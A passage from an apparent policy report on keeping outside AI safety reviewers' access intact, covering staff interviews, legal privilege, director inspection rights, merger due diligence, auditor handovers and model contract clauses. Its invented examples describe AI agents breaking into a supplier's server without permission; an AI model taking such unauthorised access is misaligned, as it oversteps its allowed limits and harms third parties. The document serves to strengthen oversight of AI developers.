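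| The company's law firm | Privilege, which keeps the conversation from outsiders | The company owns the privilege and can use her answers against her |
| An outside reviewer | Whatever the access agreement provides | No whistleblower law clearly applies |

### The warning that company lawyers give

When something goes wrong, employees may face questions from their employer's lawyers before any reviewer arrives. American lawyers begin such interviews with a warning named after *Upjohn Co. v. United States*, a 1981 Supreme Court case. Lawyers for Upjohn, a drug maker, had questioned its managers about payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The court held that legal privilege could protect what employees at any level told the company's lawyers.

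When a company's lawyers question an employee, they tell her that they represent the company, not her. They explain that the conversation is privileged, but that the privilege belongs to the company, which alone may decide to waive it and share what she said with others, including prosecutors. They usually also ask her to keep the conversation confidential. An employee who mistakes them for her own lawyers may admit to a mistake and lose her job over it.

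Privilege covers what an employee tells the company's lawyers but not the events themselves, so she can still describe to a regulator what she saw. However, she can't make the company publish her account. People who spoke to the law firm WilmerHale after Sam Altman's dismissal had no way to ensure that their evidence reached the public, and OpenAI released only a summary.

An independent reviewer can publish, subject to the access agreement, and has no duty to defend the developer. But an employee's conversation with the reviewer is probably not privileged, so a court could order the reviewer to hand over the notes. California is suing OpenAI, so that could well happen. The employee is also still bound by her duty of confidentiality, unless the developer has lifted it for this purpose. If the developer's law firm hired the reviewer, the conversation may be privileged, but the developer would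 then control the privilege.

Reviewers should open each interview with a warning. The reviewer should tell the employee who hired and pays him, whether her employer knows about the meeting, who will see her name, and which subjects the agreement allows her to discuss. He should also say that he can't give her legal advice, and that he will protect her identity but can't promise to keep it secret if a court orders him to disclose it.

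### Writing the interview terms

The agreement should first prevent the managers under review from choosing who is interviewed. It can approve for interview everyone who worked on a given training run, its monitors or the decision to release the model, rather than listing people by name. The developer could still exclude someone for a reason the contract allows, but the exclusion would go into the log of refused requests.

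A reviewer can hide which staff asked to talk by also interviewing staff who didn't. Suppose two members of a 40-person team have quietly asked to talk. If the reviewer interviews only those two, their manager will know who they are. If the reviewer interviews 20 people, including both volunteers, a manager who picks an interviewee at random has only a one in ten chance of picking a volunteer. This takes many hours, and it fails if the report repeats a detail that only one person knew, so the reviewer has to check each quotation for such details.

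Employees outside the approved group should be able to approach the reviewer in confidence. The reviewer has already signed a confidentiality agreement, so a short conversation about safety adds little risk of a leak. If an employee raises something secret, such as a model's architecture, the reviewer can stop the conversation and ask the developer for records on it, without saying who prompted the request. The agreement should also provide an approved encrypted channel. Korbak and Greenblatt used Signal alongside Slack, and a company that forbids private apps has to offer a channel that staff trust as much.

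Managers should not attend staff interviews. The developer's lawyers should not attend either, because an employee will speak carefully in front of them and may think they represent her. She should be free to bring her own lawyer or a colleague. If the developer worries about trade secrets, it can brief her beforehand on what to leave out.

Notes are harder to protect when the reviewer works on the developer's devices, as Apollo does. Unless the contract forbids it, the people who administer those devices might read the notes soon after an interview. The reviewer can use code letters for employees in an encrypted file and keep the list of names off those devices, since names alone contain no trade secrets. If the developer requires a record of formal conversations, the record can give the date and subject without the employee's name, which stays on the reviewer's list. The agreement should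 also state how long the reviewer keeps the notes, because destroying them after a lawsuit has begun could break the law.

Since no whistleblower law clearly covers these conversations, the contract has to protect staff from retaliation. The developer would tell all staff in writing that they may answer the reviewer's questions, and promise not to punish honest answers, even if someone reveals too much, since the reviewer is bound to secrecy. An employee who loses her job or a promotion within a year of an interview could ask the neutral person who settles redaction disputes to examine the reasons. The reviewer would confirm to that person that the interview took place, so the developer would not need a list of interviewees in advance. The contract should say that employees can enforce this promise themselves, because they don't sign the contract and a court might otherwise reject their claims.

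Such a clause would not protect anyone who sold a model's design to a rival. In a case like Korbak's, the company would have to show the neutral person what the employee had disclosed, to whom and when. It could do so privately, which would respect OpenAI's wish to keep employment matters out of public view.

### Staff who have left

A change of leadership often drives out the staff who know most about the previous leaders. A new chief executive can stop them from talking to a reviewer, because confidentiality duties normally continue after a job ends. New leaders may also waive these duties selectively, letting former staff criticise the previous leaders but not the executives who stayed.

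The developer should sign a release in advance that lets former staff discuss safety with the reviewer. Later managers should not be able to withdraw it for events that happened before they arrived. People on an approved list should stay on it after they leave, because a list limited to current employees would exclude former staff like Korbak.

Fear of losing money can silence people as effectively as a contract. Former employees of a private company often hold shares that they can sell only with its permission, so the release should also bar the developer from cancelling shares or blocking a sale because someone spoke to the reviewer. Severance agreements should also let people speak to the reviewer, or a departing engineer may give up that right in exchange for a few months' pay.

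The reviewer should also offer an interview to every departing member of the safety staff, ideally in their last two weeks, when they still remember the details and can point to the files that would confirm them. The reviewer can ask for a private address at the same meeting, since the company's directory will soon stop listing the person.

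## What can a new board or a buyer inspect?

Directors and buyers can inspect safety records without an access agreement. But a director loses that right when she leaves the board, and a buyer can't see most of the records until it has agreed on a price.

### The rights of a sitting director

Company law varies by jurisdiction, but Delaware's matters most in the United States. Perkins Coie's *Delaware Significantly Narrows Scope of Stockholder Inspection of Corporate Books* cites the governor's office, which counts 2.2 million entities registered there. Delaware's attorney general also reviewed OpenAI's restructuring.

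Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, as published by Counsel Stack, lets any director examine the company's books and records "and other corporate records" for a purpose reasonably related to her position as a director. If the company refuses, she can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, for an order. The company then has to prove that her purpose is improper.

A director can inspect the safety files because the statute covers "other corporate records". Since 2025 it has defined "books and records" as a short list of formal papers that does not include incident reports, but the limits on what the court may order apply only to cases that stockholders bring. A director who wants to know why nobody acted on an alert can therefore ask for the monitoring log, the incident report and the staff messages. The company would struggle to argue that her purpose was improper, unless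 perhaps she also worked for a rival. The court can attach conditions, so it might let her read training code at the office without copying it.

A board majority rarely needs section 220, because it can tell the chief executive to open the files and can replace him if he refuses. Section 220 helps a single director when management or the other directors withhold information from her.

The statute leaves some gaps for a director of an AI developer, each of which the bylaws could fill in a sentence. It lets a stockholder inspect records through a lawyer or other agent, but its provision on directors doesn't mention agents. No director can read a million log entries alone, so the board should resolve in advance that any director may bring a technical expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The statute also covers subsidiaries' records only in its provisions on stockholders. If a subsidiary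 owns the models and logs, a director of the parent company may have to argue about whether the parent controls them.

### What a removed director loses

Section 220 does not mention former directors. Because it ties the right to inspect records to a director's position, a removed director probably can't use it, even to examine events from her own term. If she owns shares, she still has a stockholder's narrower inspection rights.

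A court can still call her as a witness to what she saw. But she no longer decides whether the company keeps its legal advice secret, and her duty of confidentiality may prevent her from showing copies to anyone.

A director who expects a dispute should therefore ask for records early, in writing, and name them as precisely as possible. OpenAI's board broke up within five days in 2023, which is probably too fast for any court to act. Even an unanswered request has some value, because it stays in the company's files, where the next director can see what to look for.

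### What stockholders can see since 2025

Stockholders used to have a better chance of obtaining internal messages. Mondaq's *An Updated Primer on Delaware Books and Records Demands* describes what Delaware courts called officer-level materials, meaning communications among officers or employees that never reached the board. Amendments in force since 25 March 2025 ordinarily prevent stockholders from obtaining most of this material. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the amendments also apply retroactively, except to demands made and lawsuits filed by 17 February 2025.

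A stockholder can now ask for the company's charter and bylaws, board minutes, materials given to the board in connection with its actions, annual financial statements and a few other formal records. Some of these, such as the financial statements, are subject to a three-year limit, but board minutes and board materials are not. She must make her demand under oath, describe her purpose and the records with reasonable particularity, and show that the records specifically relate to that purpose. The company may redact anything that doesn't specifically relate to it.

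If a developer's agents break into a supplier's computers and the board later votes to compensate the supplier, an investor who suspects mismanagement can ask for the minutes and the slides the directors saw before the vote. She ordinarily can't get the engineers' messages about the break-in, or the incident report if nobody sent it to the board. If the directors discussed the break-in but took no action, the company could argue that even the slides fall outside the list of records she can inspect. Managers who want to keep a problem from stockholders thus have a reason to keep it from the board too. A rule requiring every serious incident report to go to the board for a decision would remove managers' choice about whether to send it.

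The statute has exceptions. If a company has no board minutes, the court may order it to produce their functional equivalent, which might include chat messages if the directors make their decisions that way. The court may also order the company to produce other specific records if the stockholder shows a compelling need and proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that they are necessary and essential to her purpose. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) says it remains uncertain whether this exception will "swallow the rule". This exception would be hard to use after a safety incident because the stockholder has to prove that she needs a particular record before she has read it.

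Once she is in litigation with the company, she can seek documents like any other litigant. A large investor can avoid much of this trouble by negotiating access to safety records before buying shares.

### Who controls the lawyers' files

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985) that new management that takes control of a company also gains the authority to keep or waive the company's attorney-client privilege. This includes any privilege over an investigation by the company's lawyers.

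A federal regulator was investigating Chicago Discount Commodity Brokers and suspected its officers of misappropriating customers' money. The company's only remaining director, Frank McGhee, agreed to the appointment of a receiver, John Notz. Notz put the company into bankruptcy and became its trustee, the person in charge of a bankrupt company's property and affairs.

When the regulator questioned the company's former lawyer, Gary Weintraub, he refused to answer 23 questions, citing privilege. Notz waived the privilege for everything up to the day he was appointed. McGhee and his brother Andrew, who had resigned as a director six days before the appointment, argued that Notz could not waive it over their objection.

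The court held that the bankruptcy trustee could control the company's privilege. Both sides agreed that when a solvent company changes managers through a takeover, a merger, a loss of shareholder confidence or an ordinary succession, the new managers control the privilege. The court reasoned that a bankruptcy trustee does the work of new management and should have the same power. Otherwise, the old managers could keep investigators away from evidence of their own misconduct. In a footnote, the court added that Andrew McGhee, as a former director, had no control over the privilege.

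The parties agreed on the solvent-company rule, so the court did not have to decide whether it was correct, but the whole decision depends on it. Under the rule, a dismissed chief executive can't stop a successor board from reading or publishing what he told the company's lawyers, as part of his job, about a safety incident. He may still have his own privilege for conversations with a personal lawyer.

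The board can also ask the law firm what it found, although an oral briefing like the one OpenAI's committee received may have left few documents to hand over. The board should check the engagement letter to see whether the lawyers worked for the company or for someone else.

The rule has drawbacks. Engineers who speak frankly to company lawyers can't know who will control their statements in five years. The McGhees' side warned the court that people would speak less freely, and the court answered that officers of solvent companies already run that risk. A new board can also use the privilege to withhold a report that the previous board meant to publish. Directors must use the privilege in the company's interest, not their own, but a board facing lawsuits could reasonably conclude that withholding the report serves the company. Even then, it can release the underlying facts from ordinary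 records.

### What passes to a buyer in a merger

In September 2011 the investment firm Great Hill bought Plimus through a merger. A year later it sued the sellers, claiming they had tricked it into the purchase. It also told them it had found, on Plimus's computers, their messages with Plimus's lawyers about the deal. The sellers had not removed the messages before the merger or tried to get them back, and the merger agreement did not reserve them for the sellers. The sellers still claimed that they held the privilege over those messages.

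The Delaware Court of Chancery rejected that claim in *Great Hill Equity Partners IV, LP v. SIG Growth Equity Fund I* (2013). Section 259 of Delaware's corporation law gives the company that survives a merger "all property, rights, privileges" of the companies that merged. The court saw no reason to exclude legal privilege, since "all means all". It noted that sellers could protect themselves by contract and that some had done so.

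After the ruling, Great Hill used the messages to rewrite its complaint, according to Delaware Litigation's *Fraud Claims of Buyer Against Seller Addressed* (2014), and most of its fraud claims survived the sellers' attempt to have them dismissed. The Delaware Court of Chancery described the same default in a later case, *Shareholder Rep Services v. RSI Holdco, LLC*, in which it said that privilege passes unless the sellers act to keep it.

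New York's highest court had taken a different view in 1996, when it let sellers keep control of messages about the merger negotiations. But privilege over the company's general business still passed to the buyer. An investigation of a safety incident would normally count as general business, so the buyer should get it under either rule.

A buyer should carefully read any clause that reserves privilege for the sellers. Sellers have a fair reason to keep privilege over their lawyers' advice about the price. But if the clause also covers "investigations" or "regulatory matters", the buyer could acquire the company and still not learn what happened in an incident. The buyer can ask for a list of every investigation that lawyers ran in the past five years, with dates and subjects but no legal advice, and refuse to let the sellers reserve privilege over anything on the list.

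These rules concern mergers. In a purchase of assets, the buyer gets the lawyers' report on a model only if the contract includes it.

### The stages of a purchase

A buyer first signs a confidentiality agreement, which normally lets it use the seller's information only to assess the deal. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, have published advice on exchanging information before a merger. They expect unsuccessful bidders to follow any requirement to destroy what they received, and note that also destroying the bidders' own analyses reduces the risk of later misuse.

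Requiring bidders that drop out to destroy their notes and say nothing is sensible for price lists, but it may also keep a bidder from disclosing an unreported hazard it discovered. The agreement should let any bidder report a serious danger to the public authorities.

The seller then opens a data room, usually a secure website with selected documents. FTC staff advise sellers to share no more than the buyer needs, to release more detail as the number of bidders falls, and to block downloads of confidential files. Early bidders in an AI deal might see published system cards and a count of serious incidents, and the finalists might then read the incident reports.

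The seller decides what to upload to the data room, but a buyer can check for omissions. If the reports are numbered in sequence and the room contains 31 and 33 but not 32, the buyer should ask for 32.

Interviews with staff usually follow, often with the seller's lawyer or banker in the room. The seller tends to choose which managers the buyer interviews, and many of them own shares they can sell only if the deal succeeds. Their answers still help the buyer find records. If an answer affects the price, the buyer should ask the seller to put it in the contract.

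The purchase contract can include a warranty, a statement of fact that the seller guarantees. For example, the seller might state that it has disclosed every incident since January 2025 in which a model gained access to a system without permission. The seller lists any exceptions in a schedule attached to the contract. If the statement proves false, the buyer can claim damages and sometimes refuse to complete the purchase.

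Damages are a poor remedy for a dangerous model. A warranty is useful mainly because the risk of liability gives the seller, who knows where to look, a reason to search its own files before any claim arises. Sellers try to weaken warranties by limiting them to what they "know", so the contract should define knowledge to include anything the head of safety would have learned by asking her staff.

In the United States, the parties to a qualifying deal above $133.9 million must notify the competition authorities and wait at least 30 days before closing, and the authorities can extend the wait by asking for more information, according to Mondaq's *US Obtains Largest Penalty For Evading HSR Premerger Notification Requirements*. In an access covenant, the seller promises the buyer continued access to records and staff between signing and closing, usually except where the law or privilege forbids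 it. For an AI developer, the covenant should also require the seller to report new incidents within a few days and to stop deleting logs.

At closing, the buyer gets the rest, including the company's legal files unless the sellers reserved them.

### When the buyer is a competitor

Two competitors remain independent businesses until their deal closes, and it may never close. If it fails, a company that has seen the other's prices and product plans still has that information. FTC staff warn that such exchanges can help firms coordinate and can harm competition even if the authorities don't object to the merger itself.

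Their advice lists prices, costs and strategic plans as examples of sensitive information. An AI developer's training code and the abilities of its unreleased models are probably sensitive too, because they show what it will sell next and what that might cost to run. Most of the information in an incident report is not sensitive in this way. A seller therefore goes too far if it refuses "for antitrust reasons" to show a competing bidder any safety records, especially since the parties can have a clean team read the sensitive files.

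FTC staff say that a clean team should exclude anyone responsible for competitive planning, pricing or strategy, and that outside lawyers should vet each member. The team follows its own protocol, which sets out how members handle the files and who they may discuss them with. If the team reports to the buyer's managers, it combines or disguises the sensitive details, and a lawyer checks the report first.

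At an AI company, researchers who design or train models should probably stay off the team as well, since they could unintentionally use a rival's methods. That leaves too few people who can understand the code, so the buyer may have to hire outside experts and temporarily bar them from similar work elsewhere.

Buyers can also break the law by taking control too early, which American lawyers call gun-jumping. In July 2021 Verdun, an oil producer, agreed to buy its competitor EP Energy for $1.4 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Oil Companies to Pay Record Civil Penalty for Violating Antitrust Pre-Transaction Notification* alleges that EP let Verdun and its sister company XCL stop its planned drilling and run much of its daily business during the waiting period.

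The purchase agreement gave the buyers approval rights over EP's development work and ordinary spending, according to Mondaq's *The Toll Of Non-compliance*. The authorities also objected to the companies' sharing of sensitive information. Demetriou's *FTC secures record USD5.68 million gun-jumping penalty* reports that the authorities counted 94 days of violation.

The three companies settled in January 2025 for $5.68 million, then a record for gun-jumping. Gibson Dunn (2025) reports that the seller paid half. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Secures $5.68M HSR Gun-Jumping Penalty from 2021 Deal* adds that the settlement requires the companies to use clean-team agreements in future deals with competitors.

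A fine of a few million dollars would hardly deter a large AI developer. National Law Review's *FTC Settlement Signals Continued Scrutiny of HSR Avoidance* (2026) gives the current maximum as $53,088 a day, so 94 days would cost each company about $5 million. The developer would probably worry more about a separate investigation that delayed the purchase.

The oil case creates a problem for safety. A buyer that sees a dangerous training run before closing can warn the seller, but ordering the seller to stop the run may repeat what Verdun did when it stopped the drilling. The contract can reduce the problem by requiring the seller to keep following its own existing safety rules, so that the seller makes the decision under a standard it chose before the deal.

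The following table applies the FTC staff's advice to a buyer that competes with the AI developer it is acquiring. The law does not prescribe these levels of access. A buyer with no AI business could give its own staff much of the clean team's access.

| Stage | Incident report | Model evaluation results | Training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a confidentiality agreement | Buyer sees only what is public | Buyer sees only published results | Nobody from the buyer |
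| First data room | Buyer's deal team sees counts and short summaries | Deal team sees results for released models | Nobody from the buyer |
| Final bids | Clean team reads reports with customers' names removed | Clean team reads results for unreleased models too | Nobody, or one outside expert with a specific question |
| Between signing and closing | Clean team reads all reports, including new ones; managers get a checked summary | Clean team reads the results and can request further tests | Outside experts on the clean team, on a locked machine |
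| After closing | Anyone the new owner chooses | Anyone the new owner chooses | Anyone the new owner chooses |
| If the deal fails | Clean team returns or destroys its copies and notes | Clean team returns or destroys its copies and notes | Experts keep nothing |

Advice from the seller's lawyers stays closed until closing in every case, to preserve the privilege.

### One developer buys a rival

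In an invented example, a developer called Alder offers $9 billion for another developer, Birch, and reaches the final round of bidding. Alder's clean team consists of four outside engineers and two Alder safety staff who have no part in training models or planning products.

The team notices that report 32 is missing from the data room. Birch says that a law firm investigated that incident and that the firm's findings are privileged. The team asks instead for the monitoring log, an ordinary record. The log shows that an agent in training spent nine hours inside a supplier's server before anyone noticed.

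The team drafts a report for Alder's directors that describes the intrusion. In it, the team estimates that improving Birch's monitoring will cost $40 million and delay its next model from March to May. Alder's lawyer removes the delay from the report because a competitor could learn from it when Birch plans to launch. The directors can value Birch without the date. They lower their offer by $40 million and ask Birch to warrant that it has disclosed every intrusion since January 2025. Birch agrees, lists this intrusion in the schedule, and signs in June.

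In August, while the authorities are still reviewing the merger, the clean team sees a similar alert in a new training run. Alder's chief executive wants to order a halt, but his lawyers tell him not to. A member of the clean team calls Birch's head of safety and describes the alert. Birch's own rules require a pause after such an alert, so she stops the run for four days. If she had refused, Alder could have complained that Birch was breaking the contract or gone to the authorities, but it could not safely have taken over the decision.

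The merger closes in November. The sellers reserved privilege only over their messages about the negotiations, so Alder's directors can read the law firm's report. They learn that a manager had switched off the alert to meet a deadline, and that Birch had never disclosed an earlier intrusion from 2025. Birch's former chief executive asks them to keep the report confidential, but he has no power to make them.

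Alder can now claim against the sellers for the false warranty. Buying the company also gave Alder's directors access to everything and a reason to keep it secret. The company broke into the supplier's server twice, and publishing the report would help the supplier sue.

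## How can an auditor's access survive a change of leaders or owners?

An outside reviewer working at Birch when Alder bought it might have read the same files as Alder's directors, and she would have had no reason to protect Alder from a lawsuit. But Alder would have controlled the company that signed her contract, so it could have ended the contract or let it run out. If Alder had bought only Birch's models and hired its staff, it could have left the contract with the sellers.

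A new chief executive can end or interrupt an auditor's access even if the company isn't sold. Service contracts often let either side leave with a few weeks' notice, and a manager who would rather not dismiss the auditor can ask for a pause while the new team settles in. A six-week pause takes up about a third of a four-month review. Access can also shrink while the contract stays in force, because it depends on particular people. If the employees OpenAI has approved for Apollo to question resign, Apollo can't question anyone until OpenAI approves others.

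No AI developer or evaluator appears to have published an access agreement with a change-of-control clause. NDTV's report on METR's terms at Anthropic covers files, redactions and publication, but gives no rule for ending the arrangement early. OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, as Mowshowitz quotes them, don't mention new owners or management. The full contracts are not public and may contain such a clause, though the parties would have had reason to announce a promise that access would outlast the current management.

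Apollo's agreement covers specific models and periods, according to UA.News, so a buyer could comply with it and still move the important work to a model it doesn't cover.

Financial auditors have rules for this situation, and so do the outsiders whom American authorities place inside companies that have broken the law.

### How one financial auditor hands over to the next

In the United States, the rules are in *AS 2610*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies. It applies when an auditor has resigned, declined to stand for reappointment, or learned that the client has dismissed it or may do so. It also covers an auditor that did not finish the audit.

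A new auditor may bid for the work but should not finally accept it before questioning the old auditor. Auditors owe their clients confidentiality, so the new auditor first asks the company to let the old one answer fully. If the company refuses or limits the answers, the new auditor should ask why and consider what the restriction implies before taking the job, since it is a reason to decline.

The old auditor should then answer promptly and fully. If it holds something back, for instance because someone is threatening to sue, it should say that its answer is limited. Under the standard, it is expected to answer only after the company has chosen a successor, so that it doesn't have to brief every bidder.

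The standard lists five subjects that the new auditor's questions should cover. An AI evaluator taking over from another could ask about close equivalents.

| What the new financial auditor asks about | What a new AI evaluator could ask about |
|---|---|
| Anything that bears on the integrity of management | Whether executives gave accurate answers about tests and release decisions |
| Disagreements with management over accounting or audit procedures | Disputes over scope, refused records and redactions |
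| Warnings to the audit committee about fraud, illegal acts or weak internal controls | Warnings to the board or safety committee about incidents or weak monitoring |
| Why the old auditor thinks the company changed auditors | Why the old evaluator thinks its access ended |
| Dealings with related parties and significant unusual transactions | Models, data or training runs that the developer moved to another company |

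The next step is to review the working papers, which are the old auditor's record of what it examined and concluded. The company must again consent. The old auditor decides which papers to show and which the new auditor may copy, but it should ordinarily show those on planning, internal controls, results and other matters that will still be important next year. The new auditor can use them to plan its work but remains solely responsible for its own opinion. If it is auditing the same accounts a second time, the old papers alone are never enough to support that opinion.

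The old and new audit firms usually set the terms for sharing the old firm's papers in letters. In the PCAOB's sample letter, the new auditor promises to protect the papers like its own confidential files and to warn the old auditor if a court demands them. To get wider access, it may also promise never to comment on whether the old audit met professional standards and never to testify about its quality. AI evaluators should refuse the last two promises. If an earlier evaluator missed a dangerous behaviour because the developer steered it away from the evidence, the public needs the new evaluator to say so.

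If a new auditor finds a probable error in accounts that the old auditor approved, the new auditor asks the company to arrange a meeting of all three. If the company refuses, the new auditor has to consider resigning.

Unfinished work needs particular care. Gridsum, a Beijing software company, hired the audit firm Marcum Asia in June 2018 to audit three years of accounts, then dismissed it before it finished. Shortly before the dismissal, Marcum Asia gave its draft papers to the next firm, Haoxin, without agreeing how Haoxin could use them. The oversight board fined Marcum Asia $100,000, as CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Fines Marcum Asia $100,000 for Not Communicating Properly* reports. An evaluator who loses access halfway will also have mostly drafts to pass on, and a colleague who doesn't know which points the evaluator checked could easily publish a guess as a finding.

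Other countries give the company less control over what its old auditor tells the new one. Under the international code of ethics for accountants, if the client forbids the old auditor to answer the new auditor's questions, the old auditor must disclose that refusal to the new one. Since 2008, UK rules have required the outgoing auditor to give its successor access to the relevant information it holds. The firms still exchange access letters, but these mainly record what the new auditor may use the information for and limit the old auditor's liability. A UK-style duty would suit AI evaluators better than the American rule, which depends on the company's consent, because a new chief executive who wants to suppress a review has reason to refuse consent.

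### What a departing auditor tells the public

When a company listed in the United States changes its auditor, it must report the change within four business days under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events to investors. The company must state whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and whether the two disagreed about accounting or audit matters during the last two financial years or since then. If they did, the company must also state whether it has allowed the old auditor to discuss the disagreement with the new one.

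The company must show its account of the departure to the departing auditor and ask for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with it and, if not, where it disagrees. The company then files the letter publicly, normally within ten business days. Knowing that the auditor will comment discourages management from describing a dismissal as a friendly parting.

But the form does not require the company to explain why it dismissed the auditor. If there was no formal disagreement, investors may learn only that the company has a new auditor. British law goes further by requiring the departing auditor of a listed company, bank or insurer to send the company a statement of its reasons for leaving. The company then has 14 days to circulate the statement or ask a court to stop it. An evaluator's exit statement should combine the two approaches by giving both sides' reasons and letting each side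 answer the other.

### Monitors under Justice Department settlements

American prosecutors sometimes settle a criminal case if the company accepts a monitor. Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, agreed to one in November 2023, when it pleaded guilty to breaking money-laundering and sanctions laws, among others, and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, stepped down as chief executive under the same settlement, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The monitor's access was therefore designed for a company that was losing its leader. Blockworks' *Here are the details of Binance and Changpeng Zhao’s plea deal* adds that Zhao could not manage the company for three years from the monitor's appointment, so he couldn't return early and make the monitor's work difficult.

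Binance must give the monitor access to all the information, records, facilities and employees the monitor reasonably requests, and must use its best efforts to arrange access to former employees. Apollo's access at OpenAI is much narrower. John Reed Stark, a former head of internet enforcement at the SEC, pointed out that the filings took 13 pages just to summarize Binance's obligations (The Daily Hodl, 2023).

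The department's standard settlements also bind a buyer of the company's business. Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company, accepted this term and a monitor in its 2019 bribery settlement. If Ericsson sold a substantial part of its business, through a sale of shares or assets, the sale contract had to bind the buyer to the settlement, and the buyer had to accept in writing that prosecutors could decide whether it had broken the terms. Ericsson had to give 30 days' notice of a sale and agreed that a sale without these provisions would be void.

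Prosecutors can enforce these terms. NYU's *Meeting (and Not Breaching) DOJ And SEC Corporate Settlement Agreements* explains that the government alone decides whether a company has broken its settlement agreement, and can then prosecute the original conduct using information the company provided. For example, after prosecutors concluded that Ericsson had failed to hand over all the facts and evidence it had promised, the company pleaded guilty in 2023 and agreed to pay more than $206 million.

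The arrangement protects access only as long as the government wants it to. In September 2025, less than two years after the plea, prosecutors were discussing whether to let Binance drop its monitor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Binance Nears Deal to Escape Compliance Monitor Imposed by DOJ* (2025). Under a Department of Justice memo, prosecutors should weigh a monitor's benefits against its cost and its effect on the business, and consider what it adds to the other duties of the company's leaders. When the agreement ends, those leaders already have to certify personally, under penalty of law, that the compliance programme works. Monitors' reports usually stay confidential, so even a monitor with complete access does little to inform the public.

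### Assessors under Federal Trade Commission orders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) often requires a company that mishandled personal data to hire an outside assessor. In May 2022 Twitter accepted such an order and paid a $150 million penalty for targeting ads with phone numbers that people had given for account security. The order requires an FTC-approved outside assessor to review Twitter's privacy and security programme every two years for 20 years. Twitter must disclose all material facts to the assessor and provide all relevant information that it can't reasonably claim is privileged.

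The order requires the company to keep records and to notify the FTC within 14 days of a merger, sale or other structural change that may affect compliance. That deadline suits the FTC, which can pursue the company afterwards, but a reviewer would want earlier notice because a seller can delete many records in two weeks.

The order stayed in force after Twitter changed owners. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed its chief executive, and within two weeks the heads of security, privacy and compliance resigned. In July 2023 the company, by then called X, asked a federal court to end or change the order. The court refused that November.

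The duty to have an assessor therefore stayed in force after the owners, managers and compliance staff who accepted it were gone. An assessor arriving in December 2022 had a right to the files, but the three executives best able to explain them had left.

### What a private contract lacks

All three arrangements depend on someone with legal power over the company. A listed company must have an auditor, so if it dismisses one it has to find another, who will ask the old one what happened. An AI developer can dismiss an evaluator without hiring another. The White House accord is voluntary, so it wouldn't prevent this. A signatory could also replace a demanding evaluator with a lenient one and still say it worked with an outsider.

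A private contract also can't undo a sale the way Ericsson's settlement threatened to. If a developer sells its models without passing on the reviewer's rights, the reviewer may have a claim against the developer, which by then may own little. A court would be unlikely to take the models back from a buyer who had never heard of the agreement. But a buyer who knowingly helps a seller break a contract risks being sued too, so the reviewer should make sure that any serious buyer knows about the agreement, either by publishing the clause or by requiring the developer to put the agreement in the data room.

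The auditor's loss from a breach is also hard to value, and damages wouldn't restore access to the files, so remedies need separate treatment. The clauses below are therefore mainly meant to prevent a developer from ending access quietly. Some also take effect before new leaders arrive, when nobody yet has a reason to resist them.

### Six clauses to copy

| Clause | Closest model | Possible wording |
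|---|---|---|
| Notice | FTC orders | The developer tells the reviewer within two working days when it removes its chief executive or most of its directors, and on the day it signs a sale |
| Preservation | Record-keeping duties in FTC orders | From the day of signature, the developer keeps every record in scope until 12 months after the final report |
| No dismissal without stated cause | European audit law | The developer may end the review early only for a cause listed here, which it states in writing and the reviewer may publish |
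| Binding of successors | Justice Department settlements | The developer transfers no model, record or team in scope unless the recipient first signs this agreement |
| Handover file | AS 2610 and UK access letters | The reviewer keeps an up-to-date file for a successor, and the developer consents now to its use |
| Exit statement | Form 8-K and UK departure statements | Within ten working days of losing access, the reviewer may publish what it had seen, what remained and why access ended |

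Companies keep a planned sale of the business secret until they announce it, and an auditor who learns of it early could leak it or trade on it. A reasonable compromise is to tell the auditor in confidence on the day the buyer and seller sign. They usually then have to wait weeks for regulators, which gives the auditor time to conduct interviews and settle terms with the buyer.

The duty to preserve records should start when the agreement is signed rather than on notice of a change in leadership or ownership. OpenAI's 2023 crisis began with Sam Altman's dismissal, so a duty triggered by a notice two days later would have missed the first two days. Keeping every log for more than a year is expensive for a company whose agents produce millions of entries, so the parties can limit the duty to the training runs and incidents in scope.

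European law allows a company to dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, and specifies that a disagreement over accounting treatment or audit procedures is not a proper ground. An access agreement could limit the causes for dismissal to leaking secrets, a serious conflict of interest and failure to do the work, and state that disagreement over a finding or a request for records is never a cause. The neutral person who settles redaction disputes could decide within ten days whether a stated cause is one of these. The auditor would keep access in the meantime, under supervision if the developer alleges a leak.

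A new board may have a good reason to want a different auditor. If the old chief executive chose the auditor because it was easy to please, a clause that keeps it in place protects the wrong people. The new board should be free to add a second auditor at once and to replace the first when the agreed term ends, with a full handover. A fixed term also makes the agreement easier for a buyer to accept. Four more months of audits is a small burden on a company worth billions, but an open-ended commitment might lower the sale price or drive the buyer away.

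The reviewer can change owners too. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. If a developer buys its reviewer, the reviewer should stop reviewing it, publish an exit statement and pass the file to someone the developer doesn't own.

### What goes into the handover file

The file should let a competent stranger continue the work within a few days. It lists every record the reviewer read, with its date and location, and includes the log of refused requests, the methods used and any open questions. Each draft finding is labeled as confirmed, partly supported or only suspected. Such labels would have prevented the confusion that Marcum Asia risked with its drafts. The file leaves out the names of employees who spoke in confidence, unless they agree to talk to the next reviewer.

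Much of this material is secret, and few developers would let it leave the building. The reviewer can leave the records on the developer's premises and give the neutral person a short index that contains no trade secrets. For each record, the index lists a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if even one character of the file changes. A later reviewer can recalculate the checksums to find out whether anyone has altered a record since the first reviewer read it. If a record is missing, the index still shows that it existed.

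A developer should also agree at the start to let its auditor brief other evaluators. METR's team at Anthropic is bound by secrecy agreements, so it presumably couldn't brief a rival evaluator without Anthropic's permission. If Anthropic gave that permission now, future managers would have to withdraw it openly.

Reviewers can also adapt the Justice Department's personal certificate by having a departing chief executive sign a statement that, as far as he knows, the reviewer received everything it was entitled to. Unlike the certificate given to prosecutors, this statement would carry no criminal penalty under the contract. But if he refuses to sign, his successors have a reason to look more closely.

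### A review that loses its chief executive and its owner

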